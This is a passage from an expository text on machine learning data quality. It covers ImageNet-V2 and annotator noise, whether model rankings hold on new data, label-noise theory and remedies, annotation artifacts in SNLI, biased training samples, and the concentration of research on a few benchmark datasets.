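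Engstrom and colleagues then showed all of ImageNet-V2 and part of the original validation set to 40 new workers per image, who could not tell which set an image came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, while Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Stricter rules about which workers could take part explain some of the change, but these applied to both sets. The original votes show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the ten votes, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes causes the gap.

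To estimate how much of the drop this explains, they reweighted the new images to match the old images' selection frequencies. Using the 40 votes directly cut the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because those votes are also noisy, they then modeled the true frequencies behind them, which left a gap of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, so there is no longer clear evidence that a one-point gain on the old images corresponds to a larger gain on the new ones. This is a clear case of annotator noise causing sampling bias, since choosing images by the votes produced a harder sample even though the votes did not lean in either direction.

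One possible cause of the remaining gap is that two groups of workers approved the old images, one for the original dataset and one for the replication, while only the second group approved the new images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) instead attributes the drop to multi-label images. The two explanations may overlap, because workers may hesitate over a picture with several objects. Wrong labels are a less likely cause, since they are about equally common in both sets.

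### From a stable order to a trusted benchmark

The stable order is often taken as good news for ImageNet, by an argument with three premises:

1. Models keep nearly the same order on newly collected examples.
2. The new examples represent the cases people care about and do not just repeat the old sample's faults.
3. A method that raised scores on the benchmark also helps on those cases.
4. So researchers can trust the benchmark to tell them which methods are better.

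There is a simple reason to expect a stable order. Recht and colleagues imagine that every image has a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and that the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

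With σ = 1, two networks with skills 1.5 and 1.0 score 85.6% and 76.0% on a test set with average difficulty 0. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 76.0% and 63.8%. The weaker network loses more accuracy, but the order stays the same. The order could change only if the new images were especially hard for particular networks, which cannot happen in this model because each network has a single skill.

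Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted accuracy on data like the training data against accuracy on data that differed from it, applying the inverse of Φ to both axes so that the formula above gives a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models, accuracy on the original test set accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2. For satellite-image classifiers, the figure was 98.4%, although the training images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Simple older methods fell on the same lines as deep networks.

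But accuracy on the original data did not always predict accuracy on changed data. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the original images accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. The worst case was a test for detecting tumours in breast tissue, using slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and some models evidently handled this much better than others.

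Model rankings can even reverse when the data changes. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models that did better on the original data did worse on the changed data. In such cases, picking the model with the best original score means missing the best one for the new setting. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause such a reversal.

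A nearly perfect linear fit across all models is also little help in ranking close competitors. PNASNet and NASNet-large were 0.4 points apart on the old ImageNet images and tied, to one decimal place, on the new ones. So the first premise holds for large differences between models, as long as the new data are not too unlike the old.

The second premise is weaker. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, its pictures come from the same website and period, and its workers followed the same instructions. Both test sets share any bias from those choices, so comparing them can't reveal it. A shared fault can even help keep the models' ranking stable, as shared label errors may have done in the text-to-SQL tests.

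Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found one such bias by recreating ImageNet's classes from a large web collection, choosing images by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new dataset. Shirali and Hardt explain that people who choose images by looking at them favour typical examples, so ImageNet's pictures are too simple and stereotypical. ImageNet-V2's workers also chose images by looking at them. The models' ranking was again stable, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note, so the bias mostly affected the scores.

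### Whether better methods stay better

The studies so far trained models on the old data and tested them on the new. To find out whether a method is useful elsewhere, researchers have to train or fine-tune models on the other data too. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot for this purpose and made it deliberately unlike ImageNet. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. An algorithm chose the images by comparing web captions with dictionary definitions, and no person checked the labels.

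Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs from scratch, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s. They gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, so that they could not keep tuning until the expected order appeared. Accuracy on ImageNot ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order on both. Their improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets were also nearly proportional (a slope of 1.01). This suggests that a field competing on ImageNot instead would have adopted much the same designs.

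Networks pretrained on ImageNet adapted to CIFAR-10 notably better than networks pretrained on ImageNot when only the last layer was retrained. Salaudeen and Hardt attribute the gap to ImageNot's noisier labels, although its different classes could also contribute.

The nine designs are landmarks, chosen partly for their popularity, and most of them differ clearly in accuracy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the many small improvements published in between. In addition, ImageNot and ImageNet both consist of web pictures.

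Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, left the web behind. They took 19 ImageNet models and fine-tuned each on six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose. For models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, they measured how much a better ImageNet score helped:

| Dataset | Task | Gain for every 10 points on ImageNet |
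|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | locate proteins in microscope images | 2.9 points |
| Caltech Camera Traps | name animals in automatic photographs | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC | detect skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Cassava | diagnose leaf diseases | 0.2 |
| APTOS | grade eye damage from diabetes | 0.1 |
| EuroSAT | classify land use from satellites | 0.0 |

The gains on four of the six datasets are close to zero. For EuroSAT this is weak evidence, because nearly all the models were already at least 98.5% accurate. Scores on the eye images had plenty of room to improve, but newer network designs did not raise them. Varying the colours and angles of the training images did, by about 0.03 on the competition's scale, where 1 is perfect. With these variations, larger images and extra training data, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890.

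An earlier study found that better ImageNet models also did better on other datasets after fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues noted that all twelve of those datasets came from the web. When they used their own procedure on one of them, CIFAR-10, they saw the same strong relation, so their procedure does not explain the weak results on other datasets.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The models tested in ImageNot include AlexNet, and the trend in Fang and colleagues' data also looks much stronger when the weakest models are included. The large improvements of the 2010s helped nearly everywhere, while later gains on ImageNet seem to help mainly on images like those in ImageNet. The third premise therefore fails for a clinic that picks a network because it scores two points higher on ImageNet than another.

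### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on language models mostly finds that model rankings hold when the new questions are of the same kind. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording benchmark questions changed models' accuracy but largely kept their order. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), scores on public and held-out tasks differed by 2.7 points on average, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.87, which means that about one pair of models in fifteen swapped places. *SHELF* (2026) ranks 24 models on sorting library records by subject. The rankings on two collections of real records had a correlation of 0.958. Both agreed less closely with the ranking on artificial records, though that difference could be chance.

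In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine language models all scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted after the models' training data ended than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Only 56 of the puzzles were that new, and only the three largest drops clearly exceed random error. The models may have seen the old answers in training, or the new puzzles may be harder. Only three of the 36 pairs of models changed order, but Grok 4.7 fell from sixth place to eighth.

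Scores can be much lower on newly collected data. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested coding agents on recent bug reports. The best combination of agent and model solved 22.96% of the new problems from the software projects in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, while the reported scores of leading agents on SWE-bench Verified were above 60%. The reported scores often come from runs with many more attempts, and OpenAI had removed unsuitable problems from the Verified set, so the difference isn't due only to the problems being new.

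For object detection, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained one detector design separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four. Objects365 shows everyday scenes, as COCO does, and BDD100K shows streets seen from a car, as Cityscapes does. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 1:

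| Tested on | Trained on COCO | Trained on Objects365 | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.376 | 0.286 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Objects365 | 0.046 | 0.198 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.268 | 0.402 | 0.275 |
| BDD100K | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.025 | 0.298 |

The detector trained on Cityscapes scored 0.402 on Cityscapes itself and 0.025 on BDD100K, which also shows streets but includes night, rain and snow. Differences in class names explain little of this drop. Chakraborty and colleagues counted only classes that both datasets share, and accepting names with a similar meaning added at most 0.036 to any score.

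The four detectors also rank in exactly opposite orders on Cityscapes and COCO, so the best detector for one kind of scene can be the worst for another. Because the detectors differ only in their training data, the reversal doesn't show that a better design would lose its lead on the other dataset.

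## What models learn from wrong labels and accidental patterns

Unlike faults in a test set, which distort a model's score, faults in a training set change the model itself. How much harm they do depends mainly on whether they follow a pattern. If annotators mislabel pictures at random, a model that sees many similar pictures can average out the mistakes. If annotators keep calling one kind of truck an automobile, or if nearly every boat in the dataset is on water, the model learns that pattern as part of the task, and more examples only reinforce it.

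### A two-class calculation

Suppose a model has to tell trucks from automobiles, and some pictures are too blurred to settle the matter. Let η(x) be the share of pictures like x that really show a truck. The best possible classifier answers "truck" whenever η(x) is above one half. But the model learns from recorded labels. If annotators record a truck like x as an automobile with probability ρ₁, and an automobile like x as a truck with probability ρ₀, then the share of such pictures that carry the label "truck" is

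η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η(x))ρ₀.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, work out when this changes the best classifier. If both mistakes have the same probability ρ, the formula becomes

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½).

When ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so η̃(x) is above one half exactly when η(x) is. With ρ = 0.3, a picture that has an 80% chance of showing a truck gets the label "truck" 62% of the time, and "truck" is still the better answer.

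The error rate can vary between pictures because the equation holds separately at each x. Annotators could mislabel 2% of sharp pictures and 45% of blurred ones without changing the best classifier. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that when noise depends only on the input, any method that eventually finds the best classifier for the noisy labels also finds the best one for the true labels.

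A model can learn the wrong answer when annotators mistake one class for another more often than the reverse. Suppose they label 28% of trucks as automobiles but only 10% of automobiles as trucks. A blurred picture with a 60% chance of showing a truck then gets the label "truck" with probability 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 47.2%, so a model with unlimited training data would answer "automobile". It would still classify clear pictures of trucks correctly, because 72% of their labels are right. Error rates above one half, which are plausible for lay labels of the two desert snakes, would mislead the model even about clear pictures.

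With more than two classes, the true class only has to remain the most common label for a model to learn it. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the limit for uniform noise with K classes is a wrong-label rate of (K − 1)/K, or 90% when there are ten classes.

All of this assumes unlimited data. Random flips also shrink the margin by the factor 1 − 2ρ, so the number of examples needed to tell which label is more likely for a doubtful picture grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about six at ρ = 0.3 and a hundred at ρ = 0.45. The learner also has to pool similar examples. At ρ = 0.3, a method that copies the label of the single most similar training picture will be wrong on 30% of clear pictures, however much data it has. Some methods that pool examples still fail. In a simulation by Cannings and colleagues,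 one class made up 90% of the data and 30% of the labels were flipped at random. As the data grew, two common methods came close to the lowest possible error of 7.0%, but linear discriminant analysis did not. It uses the class proportions to place its boundary, and the flips made the rare class look like 34% of the data instead of 10%.

### Memorising and averaging

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Their networks still reproduced the training labels perfectly, but scored about 10% on the test images, which is chance. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks memorised those too, and test error rose steadily with the share of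 random labels.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept every correctly labeled MNIST digit and added 100 randomly labeled copies of each. A network trained on this mixture still read more than 90% of the test digits correctly. This is possible because the right label is still the most common. Of every 101 labels for a digit, about 11 are right, and each of the nine wrong labels appears about 10 times.

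Zhang and colleagues overwrote correct labels, while Rolnick and colleagues kept them all and added random ones, making the dataset up to 101 times as large. Networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. A company that cannot collect more photographs is in the situation that Zhang and colleagues studied. In both experiments, the wrong labels did not depend on the image, unlike in later work with real annotators.

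### Mistakes that people make

Wei and colleagues collected three human labels for each CIFAR-10 image. They trained the same network on the human labels and on artificial labels with the same noise matrix. Trucks were mislabeled as automobiles equally often in both sets, but in the artificial set the mislabeled trucks were chosen at random.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human mistakes | Test accuracy, artificial mistakes |
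|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

At a 9% error rate, artificial mistakes reduced accuracy by less than one point and human mistakes by five. People tend to give similar misleading pictures the same wrong label, which the network then learns. Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorised human mistakes more readily than artificial ones. The last row exaggerates the label noise a real project would face, since nobody would deliberately keep the worst of three answers.

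The extra harm was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Training with 40.2% wrong labels lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 55.5%, and accuracy with artificial mistakes from the same matrix was only 1.2 points higher. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) even found that simulated annotators' mistakes on CIFAR-100 did less damage than uniform noise at the same rate. These annotators mostly confused similar classes, and a model can still learn something about large sea animals from a picture of a shark labeled "whale". Wei and colleagues, by contrast, compared human labels with artificial ones that already confused the same classes. It is therefore hard to predict from an error rate how much accuracy will drop without knowing which examples are mislabeled.

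### Correcting the loss with a noise matrix

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which for classifiers is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes two ways to account for a known noise matrix T. The "forward" method multiplies the model's probabilities for the true classes by T before computing the loss, which converts them into probabilities for the labels that annotators would record.

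In the truck example, 28% of trucks are labelled "automobile" and 10% of automobiles are labelled "truck". Suppose a model gives a picture a 95% chance of showing a truck, but the label is "automobile". The ordinary loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0, which pushes the model hard towards the label. The forward method first calculates the probability of this label from the model's prediction and the mistake rates, 0.95 × 0.28 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 31%, and the loss falls to 1.2. On the blurred pictures that are trucks 60% of the time, ordinary training leads the model to predict a 47% chance of a truck, while the forward loss is lowest at the true 60%. The "backward" method multiplies the losses for all the possible labels by the inverse of T, which makes the average loss on noisy labels equal the average loss on correct ones.

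In practice, researchers have to estimate T. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that they can train a first network without correction, estimate T from its outputs and then train again. A small set of verified labels gives a better estimate. Without verified labels, this method, like confident learning, misses mistakes that the first network has learned from the noisy labels.

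A single matrix also averages over all the pictures of a class, but real annotators' mistakes depend on the picture. This may be why the correction helped so little in Wei and colleagues' experiments, where it raised accuracy from 87.8% to 88.2% on the majority labels and from 77.7% to 79.8% on the worst labels.

### Dropping or reweighting suspect examples

Other remedies try to find the wrong labels during training. Networks often learn simple structure before they fit noise, as *Memorization in image classification* (2026) also notes, so an example with a high loss early in training is more likely to be mislabeled. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from. DivideMix also uses two networks, but it discards only the suspect labels and trains on those images as unlabeled data. Milder versions keep every example and give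 suspect ones less weight.

These methods can recover most of the lost accuracy. With the worst human labels on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that a variant of Co-Teaching reached 83.3% accuracy and DivideMix 92.6%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix raised accuracy from 55.5% to 71.1%. Some of DivideMix's advantage comes from its stronger training recipe, which scored 2.5 points higher than ordinary training even on the original CIFAR-10 labels.

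Methods for training on noisy labels can fail when the wrong labels are easy to learn. Islam and colleagues had a pool of models label degraded images. Under heavy noise, the models labeled so many images as frogs that only 24% of the "frog" labels were right, and 49% of all labels were wrong. Ordinary training on the clean images with these labels reached 60.6% accuracy, while Co-Teaching reached only 44.9%. Co-Teaching had done slightly better than ordinary training, 65.8% to 63.3%, on an older benchmark with nearly the same error rate, where the mistakes came from weak models labeling clean images. It also did better on the new benchmark when about a fifth of the labels were wrong, 84.3% to 78.9%. So a method that helps on one benchmark with about half its labels wrong can hurt on another, and a practitioner who doesn't know the pattern of the mistakes can't tell which will happen.

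Filters that remove high-loss examples can also fail when correct labels are hard to learn. An unusual example has a high loss because the model has seen few like it. Suppose 1,000 pictures carry the label "groom", of which 50 are wrong and 30 correctly show grooms at Indian weddings. The ImageNet classifier that called such pictures "chain mail" would have a high loss on them. A filter that removes the 80 pictures with the highest loss could then remove every wrong label and every Indian groom, replacing label noise with sampling bias. Accuracy on a test set collected in the same way would barely change, because only about 3% of its grooms would be of the kind removed. Checking the high-loss examples by hand takes more work but avoids the problem.

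### Shortcuts

Training data can be faulty even when every label is correct. For example, it may contain a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the target population. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), gives the example of recognising a car by the road behind it. If most cars in the dataset are on roads, nothing in ordinary training discourages this. A test set from the same collection will not reveal the problem if most of its cars are on roads too.

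The best documented case comes from natural language inference. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 550,000 sentence pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one new sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote that at least three people are on the dock (true), that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family (possible) and that she is not taking money for them (false).

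Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the sentences crowd workers had written, without the captions they were paired with, so it could not compare the two. It still predicted the correct relation for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, against 35% for the most common answer.

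The clues came from the shortcuts workers used to write quickly. To write a sentence that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog" or "outdoors" for "beach", or just deleted words. For a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. Half of the new sentences with at least 12 words were ones that might be true. For a false sentence, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats were common in false sentences, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

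The instructions may have encouraged these habits. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, SNLI's example of a true sentence mentioned animals outdoors, and its example of a possibly true sentence had puppies running to catch a stick. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that these examples taught workers to generalise and to add purposes. Researchers call such patterns annotation artifacts.

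Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The one-sentence model clearly beat always guessing the most common answer on six datasets and did no better on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. The gains were largest where people had written the sentences, but writing habits are not the only source of clues. On a dataset converted automatically from another language task, the one-sentence model scored 86.6%, while the best published result from models that saw both sentences was 80.6%.

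Such clues matter only if full models use them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into those that the one-sentence classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), and tested three strong models that read both sentences:

| Model | SNLI, all pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

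All three models lost more than 20 points on the hard pairs. They were still right about 70% of the time, far above chance, so they must have compared the sentences to some extent. The drop probably overstates their reliance on clues, because the hard pairs were chosen for having defeated a model, and a set chosen that way tends to contain more wrong and disputed labels.

Deleting the easy pairs from the training data can create new clues. Removing every false sentence that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in true and possible sentences. Deletion also discards examples that teach real inference, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing each pattern across the three answers instead. Another approach reduces the influence of pairs that a one-sentence model can already answer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural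 Language Inference* (2026) reports that removing this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 points. That figure is weak evidence about whether the method works, because SNLI's ordinary test set contains the same clues as its training set, and a model that ignores them could just as well have scored lower.

The clues remain when language models write the pairs instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers also do well on these pairs when they are given only one sentence of each. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs worked much better on other models' pairs than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

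### Training on unrepresentative samples

A shortcut is a pattern that appears in the dataset but not in the target population. An unrepresentative sample can also distort a relationship that does exist in that population. For example, larger homes generally sell for more, but in a sample of small city flats and large run-down farmhouses, the larger homes would sell for less. A model fitted to that sample would learn to predict lower prices for larger homes.

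In their *INCONVENIENT* benchmark, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much distorted training samples harm models' performance on 200 tabular datasets. They set aside half of each dataset as a fair test set and fitted a simple linear model to the other half to measure how each column relates to the answer. They then chose training rows that made one relationship stronger, weaker or reversed, refitting the model as they added rows to confirm the change. This produced about 15,500 distorted samples. They compared models trained on each one with models trained on the undistorted training half, using the same test set.

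| Task | Measure (1 is perfect) | Average loss from the distorted samples | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category | AUC, how well the model ranks cases (0.5 is chance) | 0.18 to 0.24 | 20% to 29% |
| Predicting a number | R², the share of variation explained | 0.35 to 0.45 | 53% to 82% |

The ranges cover seven conventional methods for each task, and every method performed much worse. Checking against validation data, the usual safeguard, could not reveal the problem because that data came from the same distorted sample. If the choice of rows depends only on the input columns, and the sample still covers every kind of case, weighting the rows can undo the bias. But in this benchmark the choice also depended on the values being predicted, and Rezaeimanesh and colleagues argue that no weighting of the remaining rows can then recover the true relationship.

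The averages describe severe cases by design. An algorithm searched for rows that would distort a relationship, and the team discarded every sample that lowered performance by less than 0.1. A hospital or shop that uses whatever data it has may have a much milder bias, so the benchmark shows how models respond to this kind of bias but not how common it is.

The missing information has to come from outside the sample, and a language model trained on a wide range of text might supply some of it. In a small test, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the distorted relationships from 300 samples and asked which looked suspicious. Its top five included 37% of the five that had changed most, compared with 17% for random guessing. This would help somewhat but still miss most of the distortions. The main comparison did not include a language model as a predictor.

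### Whether larger models and broader data remove shortcuts

Many of these experiments used small networks and single datasets, so one could object that shortcuts are a problem of the 2010s that larger datasets and models are solving. In a collection of billions of pictures, some cars will be in fields and some boats on trailers, so the background predicts the label less reliably. A larger model can also learn subtler features of the object itself.

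Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public image-and-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used ImageNet and two tests for shortcuts. CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, which goes with being a woman in the data. UrbanCars asks whether a car is of a city or country type, with the car pasted onto a city or country background beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. For both, the score is accuracy on the worst subgroup, such as country cars in the city. The table shows how strongly these scores rise with model size and with the amount of training data, as rank correlations:

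| | ImageNet | CelebA (one shortcut) | UrbanCars (two shortcuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The objection holds up fairly well on data but not on model size. Larger models were better on city cars in city scenes, but hardly better when the background and the accompanying object were both misleading. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86%, 74% and 31% on their worst UrbanCars subgroup. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the third model was probably relying on the scenery.

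Sarridis and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. But it did better on UrbanCars in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13, so the safest reading is that size made no reliable difference on that benchmark.

They also attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful filtering of the training data. That figure compares models trained on a filtered collection, which averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, with models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, which averaged 54.1%. However, the two groups contain different model designs, and models trained on another filtered collection of two billion images averaged 62.8%, about the same as the 62.2% for models trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. Filtering may help, but how much seems to depend on the filter and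 the model.

The largest models in the study are small by the standards of late 2026, and its test pictures are artificial composites, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems. Other recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that large models that answer questions about pictures still name objects that aren't there, partly because those objects often appeared with the same background in training.

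Broader data removes a shortcut only if it contains enough cases that break the pattern. Web collections break some patterns but strengthen others, such as boats appearing on water, because people everywhere tend to photograph them there. A larger version of SNLI made with the same instructions would have repeated the clues left by its writers' habits. Language models that later wrote such sentence pairs left clues of their own, despite their far broader training.

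## Why research concentrates on a few datasets

Researchers have known for years that ImageNet has wrong labels and that SNLI's sentences reveal some of their answers, yet they keep using datasets like these. Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research, lists more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. A fault in such a popular dataset can affect thousands of papers.

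### Measuring the concentration

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the same catalogue to measure how unevenly researchers spread their work across datasets. They sorted papers from 2015 to 2020 by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this number to measure inequality of income. Here it is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use per dataset. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all of them use the same one. Here are three invented tasks, each with four datasets and 40 uses:

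| Uses of the four datasets | Average difference between two datasets | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25, 8, 5, 2 | 12 | 12 / 20 = 0.60 |
| 37, 1, 1, 1 | 18 | 18 / 20 = 0.90 |

By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60, as in the middle row. For comparison, the coefficient for incomes was 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country on the World Bank's list. Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient for a typical task rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the task's size and age.

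Researchers also borrow many datasets from other tasks. The table gives the median across tasks:

| Field | Share of use that goes to borrowed datasets | Share of datasets made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In the typical task, then, most of the datasets had been made for it, but researchers mostly used ones borrowed from other tasks. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers tested models on datasets made for that purpose, and many borrowed datasets such as ImageNet, which was built for object recognition.

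Language research is partly an exception. Its researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks less often, and their concentration on a few datasets rose more slowly or perhaps not at all, depending on the statistical model. Koch and colleagues suggest this may be because text is easier to collect and label than images, but they leave the question open.

Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. These figures depend on how Papers With Code records uses. Volunteers enter tasks and results, and software searches papers for dataset names to find further uses, so a paper can count as using a dataset that it only discusses. Koch and colleagues discarded uses in which the paper and the dataset had no task in common, but they got similar results when they kept them.

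Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern, but they used the same catalogue, so their study is not independent confirmation. The most popular 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. In language research, the most popular 10% appeared in as many as the rest. Part of this inequality comes from age, because older datasets have had more time to appear in papers. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 21% or 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest. Many benchmarks were little used. Only 51% of the 3,765 they examined had results from at least three points in time.

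In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) found concentration among the institutions that make benchmarks for language models. They scored each benchmark by its citations and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, then divided the score among its authors' institutions. The Gini coefficient across institutions was 0.89, and three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. The closest figure in Koch and colleagues' study, the coefficient for institutions, was above 0.80. The newer numbers are less reliable because Cebrian and colleagues had a language model infer each author's employer. They contrast this concentration with model-making, which had spread to more than 160 organisations by early 2025, although about half of the models still came from the United States.

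AI companies also report some of the same tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight releases reported MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Three reported a test of social bias, and all three used BBQ. The companies may have reported many other tests outside the 56.

### Why researchers choose the same datasets

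Koch and colleagues measured how much research concentrates on a few datasets but did not test the causes, so the usual explanations rest mainly on argument and on researchers' knowledge of their own field.

The most direct explanation is that an established dataset comes with published results to compare against. Suppose a team wants to show that its new image classifier beats 20 earlier ones. On ImageNet, the team can train its own model and copy the 20 published scores. On a new dataset, it would have to train all 21 models, and a sceptic could still suspect it of tuning its own model more carefully than the others. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that established methods benefit from years of tuned settings and supporting software, and that a new approach has to rebuild much of this before a comparison is fair.

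Kiri Wagstaff, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued in *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) that direct comparisons with scores copied from other papers fail in practice because papers differ in how they split the data, which metrics they use and how they set up their models.

Research also concentrates on a few datasets because new ones are expensive to build. ImageNet took tens of thousands of workers several years, and Koch and colleagues note that only a few institutions can obtain data such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Good tests for language models are also hard to build. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. But cost cannot fully explain the pattern in Papers With Code, because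 researchers had already built datasets for their own tasks and most papers still used ones borrowed from other tasks.

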